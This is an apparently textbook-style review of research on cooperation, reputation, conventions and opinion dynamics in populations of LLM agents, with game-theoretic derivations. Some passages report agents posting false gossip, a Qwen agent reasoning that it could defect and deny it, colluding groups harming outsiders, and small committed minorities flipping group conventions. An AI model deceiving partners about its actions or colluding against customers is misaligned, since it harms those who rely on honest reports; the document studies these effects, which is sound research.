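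In direct reciprocity, an agent helps a partner because the partner can return the favour. Grim trigger is a severe version, in which an agent permanently stops cooperating after its partner defects once. In indirect reciprocity, an agent helps a stranger who has a good record, and expects other strangers to help it because of its own record. Enforcement uses a contract or rule to change the payoffs of each action or give the decision to a third party. An agent under an enforced contract doesn't have to guess how others will react, but somebody has to enforce it. Most online marketplaces combine all three, through regular customers, public reviews and compulsory refunds.

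The standard model of indirect reciprocity is the donation game. A donor can give a recipient a benefit $b$ at a smaller cost $c$ to itself, or do nothing. Suppose $c = 1$ and $b = 5$. If every agent donates once and receives once, each gains 4 points, but a donor always saves a point by refusing. When two agents choose at the same time whether to donate to each other, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

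Now suppose that agents help everyone except those they know to have refused others, and that a donor knows the recipient's record with probability $q$. An agent that follows this rule among others like it earns $b - c$ from giving once and receiving once. An agent that never gives still receives $b$ whenever the donor doesn't know its record, so it earns $(1-q)b$ on average. Helping is the better policy when

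$$b - c > (1-q)\,b, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{c}{b}$$

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, credit this condition to the biologists Nowak and Sigmund. Donors need to recognise one recipient in five when the benefit is 5, and half of them when it is 2. A platform that lets agents change their names freely lowers $q$, the chance that a donor recognises a recipient, and can make cooperation unprofitable even if the payoffs stay the same.

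The rule also has to define a bad record. Under image scoring, every donation improves the donor's reputation and every refusal damages it, so an agent that punishes a known defector by refusing to help damages its own reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) contrasts image scoring, which is unstable under evolution, with norms that also depend on who the recipient was. Under simple standing, refusing to help a recipient with a bad reputation doesn't harm the donor's reputation. Stern judging also gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps such a recipient.

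### How selection changes a population

The condition compares two policies in a population that already cooperates. To find out whether a population would get there, game theorists use the replicator equation. Let $x_i$ be the share of agents using strategy $i$, $f_i$ their average payoff, and $\bar f$ the average payoff of the whole population. Then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

A strategy spreads if it earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less.

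Take a population of cooperators, who always donate, defectors, who never do, and reciprocators, who donate unless they know that the recipient is a defector. Assume simple standing, so that reciprocators keep their good reputation. Their payoffs from giving once and receiving once are

$$f_C = b(x_C + x_R) - c$$
$$f_D = b\,x_C + (1-q)\,b\,x_R$$
$$f_R = b(x_C + x_R) - c\,(1 - q\,x_D)$$

Let $c = 1$, $b = 5$ and $q = 0.5$ in a population that starts with 50% cooperators, 20% defectors and 30% reciprocators. Cooperators earn 3.00, defectors 3.25 and reciprocators 3.10, against an average of 3.08. At first, defectors spread fastest and cooperators decline. But as cooperators become scarcer, defectors have fewer agents to exploit, so they peak at just under a third of the population and then die out. This leaves about 70% reciprocators and 30% cooperators.

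If the population starts with 70% cooperators, 20% defectors and only 10% reciprocators, the defectors take over completely, even though this population looks just as kind. From the payoffs above, one can show that reciprocators gain ground on the population as a whole only when their share exceeds

$$\frac{c\,(1-q)}{q\,(b-c)}$$

which is one quarter here. As $q$ falls towards $c/b$, this threshold rises to 100%, so below that level of recognition reciprocators can never gain ground.

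Defectors can invade even a population that starts without any. When there are no defectors, unconditional cooperators and reciprocators earn the same, so their shares can drift by chance. If the share of reciprocators falls below 40%, a newly arrived defector earns more than average and spreads. Game theorists call the unconditional cooperators second-order free riders because they benefit from the punishment of defectors without taking part in it. An agent that cooperates with everyone can therefore make its group easier to exploit.

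### What selection means for AI agents

Selection requires only variation, copying and unequal success, so it can act on AI agents even though they do not have offspring. If users and firms switch to the agent that earns more, or copy its instructions, its share grows much as the replicator equation describes. Vallinder and Hughes interpret each new generation in their experiment as users changing agents or developers replacing those that do badly.

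Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how little the selection of strategies requires. They had populations of 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with slightly different standing instructions, solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors. One market fined agents for wrong answers, while another ignored mistakes but charged agents for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote.

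Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for text. Nobody had told the agents how they were paid, and they had no memory or feedback, so they couldn't have planned these changes. The model calculates better when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers lowered accuracy. By the end, instructions in the market that charged for text included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

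A third version of the experiment replaced agents at random. Accuracy rose there too, to 67%, although with ten runs this could be chance. Rewording may itself push instructions in some direction, but this comparison shows that rewording alone did not cause the collapse in accuracy. The agents never dealt with one another, so the experiment did not test cooperation directly. But a market could make agents more or less cooperative without rewarding or penalising cooperation itself, if cooperation tends to accompany something the market does reward or penalise.

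### The donor game over generations

Vallinder and Hughes studied how selection affects cooperation. In each generation, 12 copies of one model played 12 rounds of a donation game in which donors chose how much to give. Each agent started with 10 units, and recipients got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met more than once, which ruled out direct reciprocity. Donors saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the recipient's partner in that turn had given before, and so on for up to three steps. The six richest agents survived to the next generation, and six new ones wrote strategies after reading the survivors'. Each model had five runs of ten generations.

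Average wealth rose over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little for Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell for GPT-4o. In the examples Vallinder and Hughes print, a tenth-generation Claude agent opened by giving 62% of its resources and a GPT-4o agent by giving 6%. In a variant, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents hardly ever used this option but grew richer with it available, while Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and grew much poorer.

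Cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs. First-generation agents gave 44% and 47% of their resources in those runs, and between 50% and 54% in the other three. This looks like the threshold in the replicator example, where a small difference at the start decided the outcome, but five runs are too few to establish that a threshold exists. It is also uncertain how much of the change was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so rewriting the strategies may have increased generosity even without selection. A version with random survival, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues ran, would help to separate the two effects.

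All three models are now old, and later work has mostly adapted the method rather than repeated it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar approach to larger populations in games with many players. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma and finds OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of four newer models, whereas OpenAI's model ranked last in 2024. The game and the selection procedure both differ from those of Vallinder and Hughes, so the newer models may not fully explain the change in ranking. Still, the 2024 ranking is a poor guide to how these companies' current agents will behave.

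### Public gossip

In the donor game, the software gave every donor accurate records. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agents wrote the records themselves. Nine copies of a model played 36 rounds of the donation game with $c = 1$ and $b = 5$, and no pair met twice. After each decision, the recipient posted a message about the donor to a public log, in a tone that ranged from praise to harsh criticism. The prompts described the agents as self-interested and, in the main runs, explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium.

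Without gossip, GPT-4o Mini donated 36% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite donated 8% of the time, and the other six models never donated. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. Removing the explanation of equilibrium left DeepSeek-V3.1 at 100% and raised OpenAI's o4-mini from 98% to 100%, but lowered the rate for some other models. For the strongest models, gossip seems to have mattered more than the explanation.

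Zhu and colleagues also varied how much the future counted, which gives a sharper test of whether models understand their incentives. Their agents alternate between giving and receiving. If each later round counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, and a single reported refusal ends all future help, then a donor who keeps cooperating can expect

$$-c + \gamma b - \gamma^2 c + \gamma^3 b - \dots = \frac{\gamma b - c}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

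A donor who refuses can expect zero. Cooperation pays when $\gamma \geq c/b$, which is 0.2 in this game. (The ratio is the same as in the condition on $q$, but here everyone can read the log and the question is whether the future matters enough.)

| Model | $\gamma = 0.1$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
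| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini cooperated on the correct side of the threshold and defected on the other, while GPT-4o Mini gave to everyone regardless. When told that the game would end after 36 rounds, o4-mini cooperated 2% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 96%. This is good evidence that some reasoning models respond to incentives when the prompt states them precisely and shows how to evaluate them. It also fits the earlier finding that reasoning undermines cooperation mainly when it is limited to the current round.

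### Comparing mechanisms in CoopEval

Gossip is only one possible way to support cooperation. The CoopEval benchmark, whose one-shot and repeated games appeared in the previous section, also covers reputation, mediation and contracts. Six models played four social dilemmas in every combination. Tewolde and colleagues prove that these mechanisms, like repetition, can sustain full cooperation among selfish players. For reputation, the full proof assumes that another round is likely enough and that players also learn about their partners' earlier partners.

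A mediator is a third party that announces what it will do for players who delegate their decision to it. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone, so that delegating carries no risk of exploitation. A contract moves points between players according to their actions. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, a contract could make anyone who defects against a cooperator give that player 2 points. The defector would get 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator 2 instead of 0, so cooperating would be best whatever the other player did. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

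The table shows average earnings on the same scale as before, from 0 if all defect to 1 if all cooperate. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and applied 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, which represent users switching to models that earn more. They could not do this for reputation, where partners change every round.

| Mechanism | Equal shares of models | After selection |
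|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, also earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The effect of selection on cooperation therefore depends on the mechanism in place. With no mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and lowered every model's earnings. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed models that failed to take advantage of them. Repetition did almost as well as contracts in the end, and it requires no enforcer. But the models did not change during selection, and a developer that trained a new agent to exploit the survivors could overturn the result.

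High average earnings can also hide an unequal split. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

Reputation did worst, and more information about the past made it worse. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, which is the opposite of indirect reciprocity. This is hard to reconcile with the gossip experiment, but the conditions differed in many ways. Zhu and colleagues used a benefit five times the cost, weighted future payoffs almost as heavily as present ones, and had copies of one model play together. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, the benefit was twice the cost, each round had an 80% chance of being followed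 by another, and different models played together.

The form of the record may also matter. When Zhu and colleagues replaced written gossip with a 0 or 1 and didn't explain what the digits meant, cooperation in o4-mini fell from 98% to 20%. It rose to 99% once all the agents knew that 1 meant approval. A list of past actions also requires interpretation, because each reader has to judge whether a refusal was selfish or deserved.

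### When the gossip is false

Indirect reciprocity depends on reports, and reports can be wrong. Suppose that a fraction $e$ of them, chosen at random, state the opposite of what the donor did. Helping then raises a donor's chance of receiving help later by $q(1-e) - qe$, so the condition for cooperation becomes

$$q\,(1-2e) > \frac{c}{b}$$

With a public log, cooperation survives until 40% of reports are false if the benefit is 5, and until 25% are false if the benefit is 2.

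Zhu and colleagues found that agents sometimes made false reports without being told to. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had defected, and a Qwen agent condemned a donor that had given. In their model, a recipient's payoff doesn't depend on what it reports, so it has no incentive either to lie or to be accurate.

Strategic lies are a harder test. In one experiment, two attackers always defected, praised each other and accused everyone else. Most models still earned more than the attackers, because agents compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping the attackers. In another experiment, donors could post their own account next to the recipient's. DeepSeek's reasoning mode still cooperated 100% of the time and posted no false accounts. But cooperation fell from 94% to 15% in LLaMA 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% in Kimi-K2 and from 69% to zero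 in Qwen3-235B. One Qwen agent reasoned that contradictory reports would leave later partners unsure whom to believe, so it could defect and deny it.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their system generally withstands such deception, but this seems too generous because three of the eight models largely stopped cooperating. The public log also made the agents' task easier, since every message came directly from someone involved and false claims could not spread from agent to agent.

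### Cooperation against outsiders

Reciprocity can also keep a group united while harming people outside it. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested a theory that human cooperation grew out of repeated interaction combined with rivalry between groups. Six copies of a small model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with neutral labels for the actions and the option to leave a match early. In one condition, each agent played all the others for its own score. In another, two teams of three competed and agents played only their rivals. The third combined the two, so agents played teammates and rivals and pursued both a personal and a team score.

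| Model | Repetition only | Rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Combining repetition with rivalry raised cooperation in Qwen3 and Phi-4, mostly in matches between teammates. Of the three models, Phi-4 showed the widest gap between how it treated teammates and how it treated rivals. Cogito cooperated most under rivalry alone, but it also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of play.

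The shared team score may explain this cooperation without any effect of rivalry. With the payoffs in the prompt, two cooperating teammates earn 6 points between them, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent that wants a high team score therefore faces no dilemma with a teammate and should always cooperate. Teammates played each other in 6 of the 15 matches in the combined condition and in none under rivalry alone. Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more on the first move, when the prompt did not identify the opponent, but two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so the team score could have affected that move too. A version with teammates and a team score but no rival team would show whether competition has an additional effect.

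Whatever the cause, a higher cooperation rate here partly measures favouritism. The same ambiguity affects every mechanism in CoopEval, because a contract that binds two sellers to honest dealing could equally bind them to a high price. Selection would not correct this, because the replicator equation includes only the players' payoffs. If colluding sellers earn more, firms will copy their agents, however much customers lose. Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion, as do Vallinder and Hughes, who leave open how to build agents that learn to cooperate when society benefits but refuse to collude.

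Letting outsiders influence the players' reputations is a partial answer. Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market in which buyers reviewed sellers, who could save money by supplying poor goods. When agents ran on DeepSeek's reasoning mode, sellers chose high quality 11% of the time without reviews and 99% with them. The reviews gave sellers a reason to satisfy their customers, but would protect buyers less if all the sellers had agreed to supply poor goods and buyers could not shop elsewhere.

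## Shared conventions and the effect of group size

Reputation and contracts help when agents can gain by exploiting one another. In many groups, agents have nothing to gain that way and only need to make the same choice, such as which file format to use.

Such situations are coordination games, like the stag hunt. In the simplest version, two players each pick word A or word B. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. If the partner picks A with probability $p$, a player expects $150p - 50$ points from A and $100 - 150p$ from B, so A is the best response whenever $p$ is above one half. Everyone using A is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everyone using B. Both remain equilibria even if one word is somewhat worse. If matching on B earned only 90 points, B would still be the best response whenever the partner was more than about 52% likely to pick it, so a group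 that started with B could keep using it indefinitely.

### Conventions, norms and opinions

A convention is a shared choice that each agent prefers to follow as long as the others do. Other choices would have worked too, so separate groups often end up with different ones. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites a survey of more than 300 Indian villages. Within a village, almost every landowner and labourer divided the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages, even where soil and rainfall were similar.

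Breaking a social norm brings disapproval. Jumping a queue benefits the person who does it, but other people's annoyance deters most of us. Breaking a convention has no such benefit, since someone who uses a word nobody else knows fails to communicate. Opinions differ from both because an agent can hold one without caring whether others agree. An agent that switches words to match its partner has adopted a convention without changing its opinions.

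Anagnou and Salge define norms broadly enough that the points two agents lose when their choices don't match count as a penalty they impose on each other. Under a narrower definition, the mismatch is only a failure to coordinate.

### The naming game

Researchers often study conventions with the naming game. In the classical version, which *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes, each agent keeps a list of words for the same object. At each step, a random speaker says one of its words to a random listener. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it to its list. The lists grow at first, then pairs begin to agree, and finally one word takes over quickly. The number of steps needed to reach consensus grows as $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of agents, so a group four times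 as large needs eight times as many steps, or twice as many per agent.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced these simple agents with language models. In the main experiment, the software repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random. Each agent's prompt contained the rules, ten letters in shuffled order, and a record of its last five interactions. The two agents chose a letter at the same time. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't, and then saw the other's choice.

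The prompt described a game with one other player and did not mention a group. Agents could not see which letters were popular, and they were rewarded only for matching their partner. Even so, groups running on each of the four models settled on a single letter. With three of the models, this happened within 15 rounds. A round has as many interactions as there are agents, so each agent had taken part in about 30 interactions by then. Groups running on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

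### A preference that no single agent has

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even though all the letters earned the same reward. Part of the reason is that individual agents prefer certain letters. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with "A", so groups always settled on it.

But groups developed preferences that their members lacked, which Flint Ashery and colleagues call collective bias. Their clearest evidence comes from trials with only two letters, Q and M. The table gives the share of agents that chose M when their memory was empty, and how many of 40 groups settled on M. The last two columns give the number of stubborn agents needed to overturn each convention.

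| Model | First choice M | Groups settling on M | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the first choices differs significantly from an even split. The group results clearly do for the three Llama models, but not for Claude, whose groups split 26 to 14. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

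The bias comes from how agents react to their memories. After one match, Llama 3.1 repeated the winning letter about 99% of the time, and after one mismatch it nearly always switched to its partner's letter. It did this equally for Q and M, but after two mismatches in a row it favored M. It switched to M 85% of the time if its latest partner had chosen M, but to Q only 45% of the time if its latest partner had chosen Q. By their third interaction, agents chose M 56% of the time overall. This made matches on M more common, and those matches filled more memories with M. Testing the model with an empty memory can't reveal this bias.

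Preference training does not seem necessary for such a bias. Flint Ashery and colleagues also examined the base model of Llama 3.1, using two random strings between which it initially had no preference. By its second interaction, it chose one of them 63% of the time. However, they calculated only its first three choices and did not run a whole group. The base model also reacted weakly to success. After a match, it repeated the string 47% or 69% of the time, depending on the string. It is therefore unclear whether a group of base models would settle on a convention.

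### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how stable these conventions were by starting groups in full agreement and adding a committed minority of agents that always used the other letter. Everyone switched to that letter if the minority exceeded a critical number, but the group stayed mixed if it was smaller.

In experiments with people, a group's convention changed once about 25% of its members were committed to an alternative. Claude's threshold was close, at 21%, but the full range was 2% to 67%. The threshold could also differ sharply within the same model, depending on which convention the group started with. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q moved to M without any committed agents, while 10 of 24 agents had to push for Q before a group would leave M. The exact numbers are rough, since each rests on three to ten runs, but the asymmetry in the newer Llama models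 is large. An attacker who wanted to change what such a group does might need a single agent or nearly half of them, depending on the direction of the change.

### From two agents to a million

Most of these experiments used one group size. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied the whole range of group sizes in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman", again with a memory of five interactions.

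Running a live model for every choice in a large group would cost far too much. But when agents choose between two words, an agent's memory can be in only 1,365 states. The researchers gave the model each state once, recorded its probability of choosing each word, and had simulated agents draw from those probabilities. The results closely matched those of live models when they ran both. This let them simulate groups of up to a million agents, as Quadir reports in an announcement from City St George's, University of London.

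Larger groups were more predictable for every model and every pair of words. Single GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups that reached agreement increasingly chose "African":

| Agents in the group | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups settling on "African" | 59.9% | 72.0% | 98.1% | 100% |

Above a critical group size, every group that agreed at all agreed on the same word. Llama 3.1 reached this point with only two agents for "short" and "tall", whereas Qwen's QwQ-32B needed around ten thousand for "Black" and "White". (*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) discusses a different critical size, above which agents that can see everyone's opinion stop agreeing, so that one concerns the pull of a visible majority.)

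Groups sometimes reversed their agents' individual preference instead of exaggerating it. Single Llama agents and small groups of them preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay". The classical naming game can magnify a bias its agents already have, but doesn't create or reverse one. The group's choice also depended on the model. Between "her" and "his", large groups of Qwen and Phi-4 agents chose "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents chose "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

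The researchers also let agents add short written reasons for their choices. The bias still appeared and grew with group size. This check was limited to smaller groups because it cost more, and it didn't cover reversals.

### Why large groups become predictable

A slight bias can decide the outcome in a large group but not in a small one. Suppose that each agent independently starts with A with probability 0.55, and that the group adopts whichever word most agents start with. In a group of $N$ agents, A leads B by $0.1N$ agents on average. Chance typically shifts this lead by about $\sqrt{N}$ agents in either direction.

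With 25 agents, the expected lead is 2.5 and the typical shift due to chance is 5, so chance often outweighs the bias and A wins only 69% of the time. With 101 agents, A wins 84% of the time. With 1,001 agents, the expected lead is 100 and the typical shift is only 32, so A wins 99.9% of the time. The same bias has more effect in larger groups because the expected lead grows in proportion to $N$, while the typical shift grows only as $\sqrt{N}$.

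More generally, if agents start with A with probability $p$, the lead overtakes the typical shift at about

$$N = \frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}$$

Halving the bias therefore quadruples the group size needed. The group needs roughly 540 agents for A to win 99% of the time when $p$ is 0.55, and 13,500 when it is 0.51. Critical sizes can differ greatly between pairs of words whose biases differ by only a few percentage points.

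This calculation explains how groups magnify a bias, but reversing one requires feedback between agents. Suppose that A takes over whenever more than 40% of agents start with it, because agents remember matches on A better, and that each agent starts with A 45% of the time. A group of a thousand will have about 450 initial users of A, well above the 400 threshold, and will almost always settle on A, even though every agent prefers B when tested alone. The starting share varies much more in small groups, so about 27% of groups of ten would start with three or fewer users of A and settle on B.

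Flint and colleagues' theory of large populations does the same for the real models, with 1,365 memory states instead of two words. Let $x_k$ be the share of agents whose memory is in state $k$, and let $P_k(i,j)$ be the probability that an agent in state $i$ moves to state $k$ after meeting an agent in state $j$. In an infinitely large group, where chance averages out,

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j \;-\; x_k$$

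The sum counts agents that enter state $k$ when they interact, and the last term counts those that leave it. Physicists call this a mean-field theory, because each agent in effect meets the average of the group.

Full agreement on either word is normally a fixed point, a state the group stays in once it gets there. The researchers then checked whether a small disturbance would die out or grow. In most cases, either only one agreement was stable and the group had to end there, or both were stable and the starting point decided the outcome, as in the 40% example. For "less" and "more" in Llama, neither agreement was stable, which explains why large Llama groups never settled on one of those words. The theory correctly predicts where large groups end up, but because it assumes an infinite group, finding the critical size requires simulations.

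### What a test at one size can miss

Suppose a developer has 20 groups of ten GPT-4o agents choose between "White" and "African". About 14 groups would choose "African". Twenty fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time, so the developer could reasonably conclude that the agents had no collective preference. Yet a group of a thousand copies of the same agent would choose "African" practically every time. More runs with groups of ten would reveal this preference. But for the Llama agents that preferred "straight" in groups of five or fewer, more runs at those sizes would not reveal that the preference reverses in larger groups.

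Flint and colleagues therefore recommend testing a range of group sizes. With stored probabilities, this takes little compute for a game with two words and a short memory. Agents that write long messages have far too many possible memories for this method, so testers will probably have to run several sizes that their compute allows and look for a trend.

Besides group size, a single test also fixes which agents can meet. In Flint and colleagues' simulations, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) placed the same simulated agents on networks where they met only their neighbours. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won on every network. But in groups of 10,000 GPT-4o agents, "she" always beat "he" when everyone could meet, while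 "he" won 95% of the time when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Fixed neighbours also allowed large Llama groups to agree on "young" or "old", which they never did when everyone could meet.

The network mattered more when committed agents tried to overturn a convention. When a few agents had far more links than the rest, committed agents in those positions typically had to make up only 3% of the group to succeed, compared with 16% if placed at random and 35% in the least connected positions. For most models, conventions were easier to overturn on networks than in tests where everyone could meet.

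The layout of the prompt can determine whether a convention forms. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game on 12 open models, and ten of them usually formed conventions. One of these ten, Phi-3, formed conventions in 90% of runs when the prompt described each agent's persona in a sentence, but in none when the description appeared as a table.

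### From names to values

Some critics doubt that these experiments show social behaviour. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave the rules to 14 models. Most identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, so the agents might be reproducing material about such games from their training data. In a 2025 *Reply*, Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that all the models they asked identified the game as one against a single partner. If the agents had kept repeating their first successful choice, as the models recommended, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the group would never have agreed.

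Knowledge of the game probably explains why agents try to match and why they repeat what worked. It doesn't explain why M beats Q, why two models with the same initial preferences choose opposite words, or why the winner can change at six agents. Bin Tareaf's results suggest that showing all agents the names in the same order explains part of the agreement, but not all of it. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, seven of eight models still always reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Flint Ashery and colleagues had avoided this shared cue by shuffling the letters from the start.

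The words in Flint and colleagues' experiments have social meaning, but in the game they are only labels for two moves with equal payoffs. A group that settles on "gay" has not expressed a view about gay people, and neither outcome is better for anyone. The term "collective misalignment" in the paper's title is easy to misread, because the researchers describe the bias as a gap between individual and group preferences, not as a departure from human values.

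Anagnou and Salge add that the experimenter gave the agents a reason to agree. An agent told to collect points for matching will try to match, so the experiments can't show what agents would treat as important without that reward. Their example is a purchasing agent whose instructions are to get a good deal, but whose training also inclines it to help the seller's agent. No score determines how it should weigh the two, and a practice that spread among many such agents would depend on what training had taught them to care about.

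The naming game gives a reason to look for size effects in decisions of this kind, provided that agents respond to one another and benefit from being consistent. For instance, moderation agents on a large forum might each be only slightly inclined to remove borderline posts, but if they also learned from one another's rulings, removal could become the rule across the forum. A game about letters can't show whether this would happen. Anagnou and Salge propose experiments that would come closer to answering this, in which groups of base and fine-tuned models face the same value-laden choice, once with an explicit payoff and once without.

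## How opinions form through mutual influence

Agents in the naming game earn points for matching, whereas agents that discuss nuclear power or immigration earn nothing by agreeing. They may still change their minds after reading one another's arguments. Researchers usually place these opinions on a numerical scale, for example from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour), and track how they change from round to round.

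A group is in consensus when its members all hold the same opinion, or nearly the same one. It is polarized when opinions gather at two opposite poles, and most polarized when two equal camps sit at the ends of the scale. In a fragmented group, opinions form several separate clusters. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, reserve the term "fragmentation" for more than two clusters, while Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, treat polarization as a special form of fragmentation. A group whose members all hold the same extreme opinion is in consensus, not polarized.

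### Three classical models

The simplest model is DeGroot averaging, which the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to agent $j$. Each agent's weights add up to 1. Suppose two agents start at 0 and 100, and each gives the other a weight of 0.15. Their opinions move to 15 and 85, then to 25.5 and 74.5. The gap shrinks by 30% each round, and both approach 50.

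A group always reaches consensus in this model if influence can travel from every agent to every other and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion. The final opinion is an average of the starting opinions, in which the agents that others listen to count for more. The speed depends on $\lambda_2$, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, which is the factor by which disagreement eventually shrinks each round. Disagreement halves about every

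$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

rounds. In the example, $\lambda_2$ is 0.7 and the halving time is 1.9 rounds. Groups with more connections usually have a smaller $\lambda_2$ and agree sooner.

People often keep disagreeing, however long they talk. The Friedkin–Johnsen model allows for this by keeping each agent partly attached to its first opinion:

$$x_i(t+1) = \gamma \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-\gamma)\,x_i(0)$$

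The number $\gamma$ is the coupling, which measures how far an agent's opinion moves when its neighbours' opinions change. Take the same two agents, and let each listen only to the other. Their opinions stop moving when

$$x_1 = \gamma x_2 \quad \text{and} \quad x_2 = \gamma x_1 + (1-\gamma)\cdot 100$$

which gives $x_1 = 100\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ and $x_2 = 100/(1+\gamma)$. With a coupling of 0.15, the agents end near 13 and 87. With a coupling of 0.43, they end near 30 and 70. Stronger coupling narrows the gap, but only a coupling of 1 would close it.

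In bounded-confidence models, agents ignore opinions too far from their own. In the version by Hegselmann and Krause, each agent averages the opinions, including its own, that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|I_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in I_i(t)} x_j(t), \qquad I_i(t) = \{\,j : |x_i(t)-x_j(t)| \leq \varepsilon\,\}$$

Suppose six agents start with opinions at 0, 10, 20, 80, 90 and 100. If $\varepsilon$ is 25, the three low agents settle at 10 and the three high ones at 90. If $\varepsilon$ is 60, the agents at 20 and 80 are just close enough to influence each other. They move towards the middle, the others follow, and within a few rounds all six are at 50.

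In all three models, each new opinion is an average of opinions that agents already hold or once held, so no agent can move outside the starting range. Bounded confidence can split a group into camps, but it can't push camps at 40 and 60 out to 0 and 100. Starnini and colleagues describe other models in which camps can move apart like this, for instance because agents move away from views they strongly oppose.

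### The network sets the pace, the model the destination

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) compares DeGroot's predictions with discussions among 20 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents started for, against or neutral on one of eight topics, such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work, and exchanged short texts with their neighbours for 80 rounds. In most experiments, the researchers prompted agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 80% if they were "self-confident" and 60% if they were "open-minded". A separate model scored every text, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

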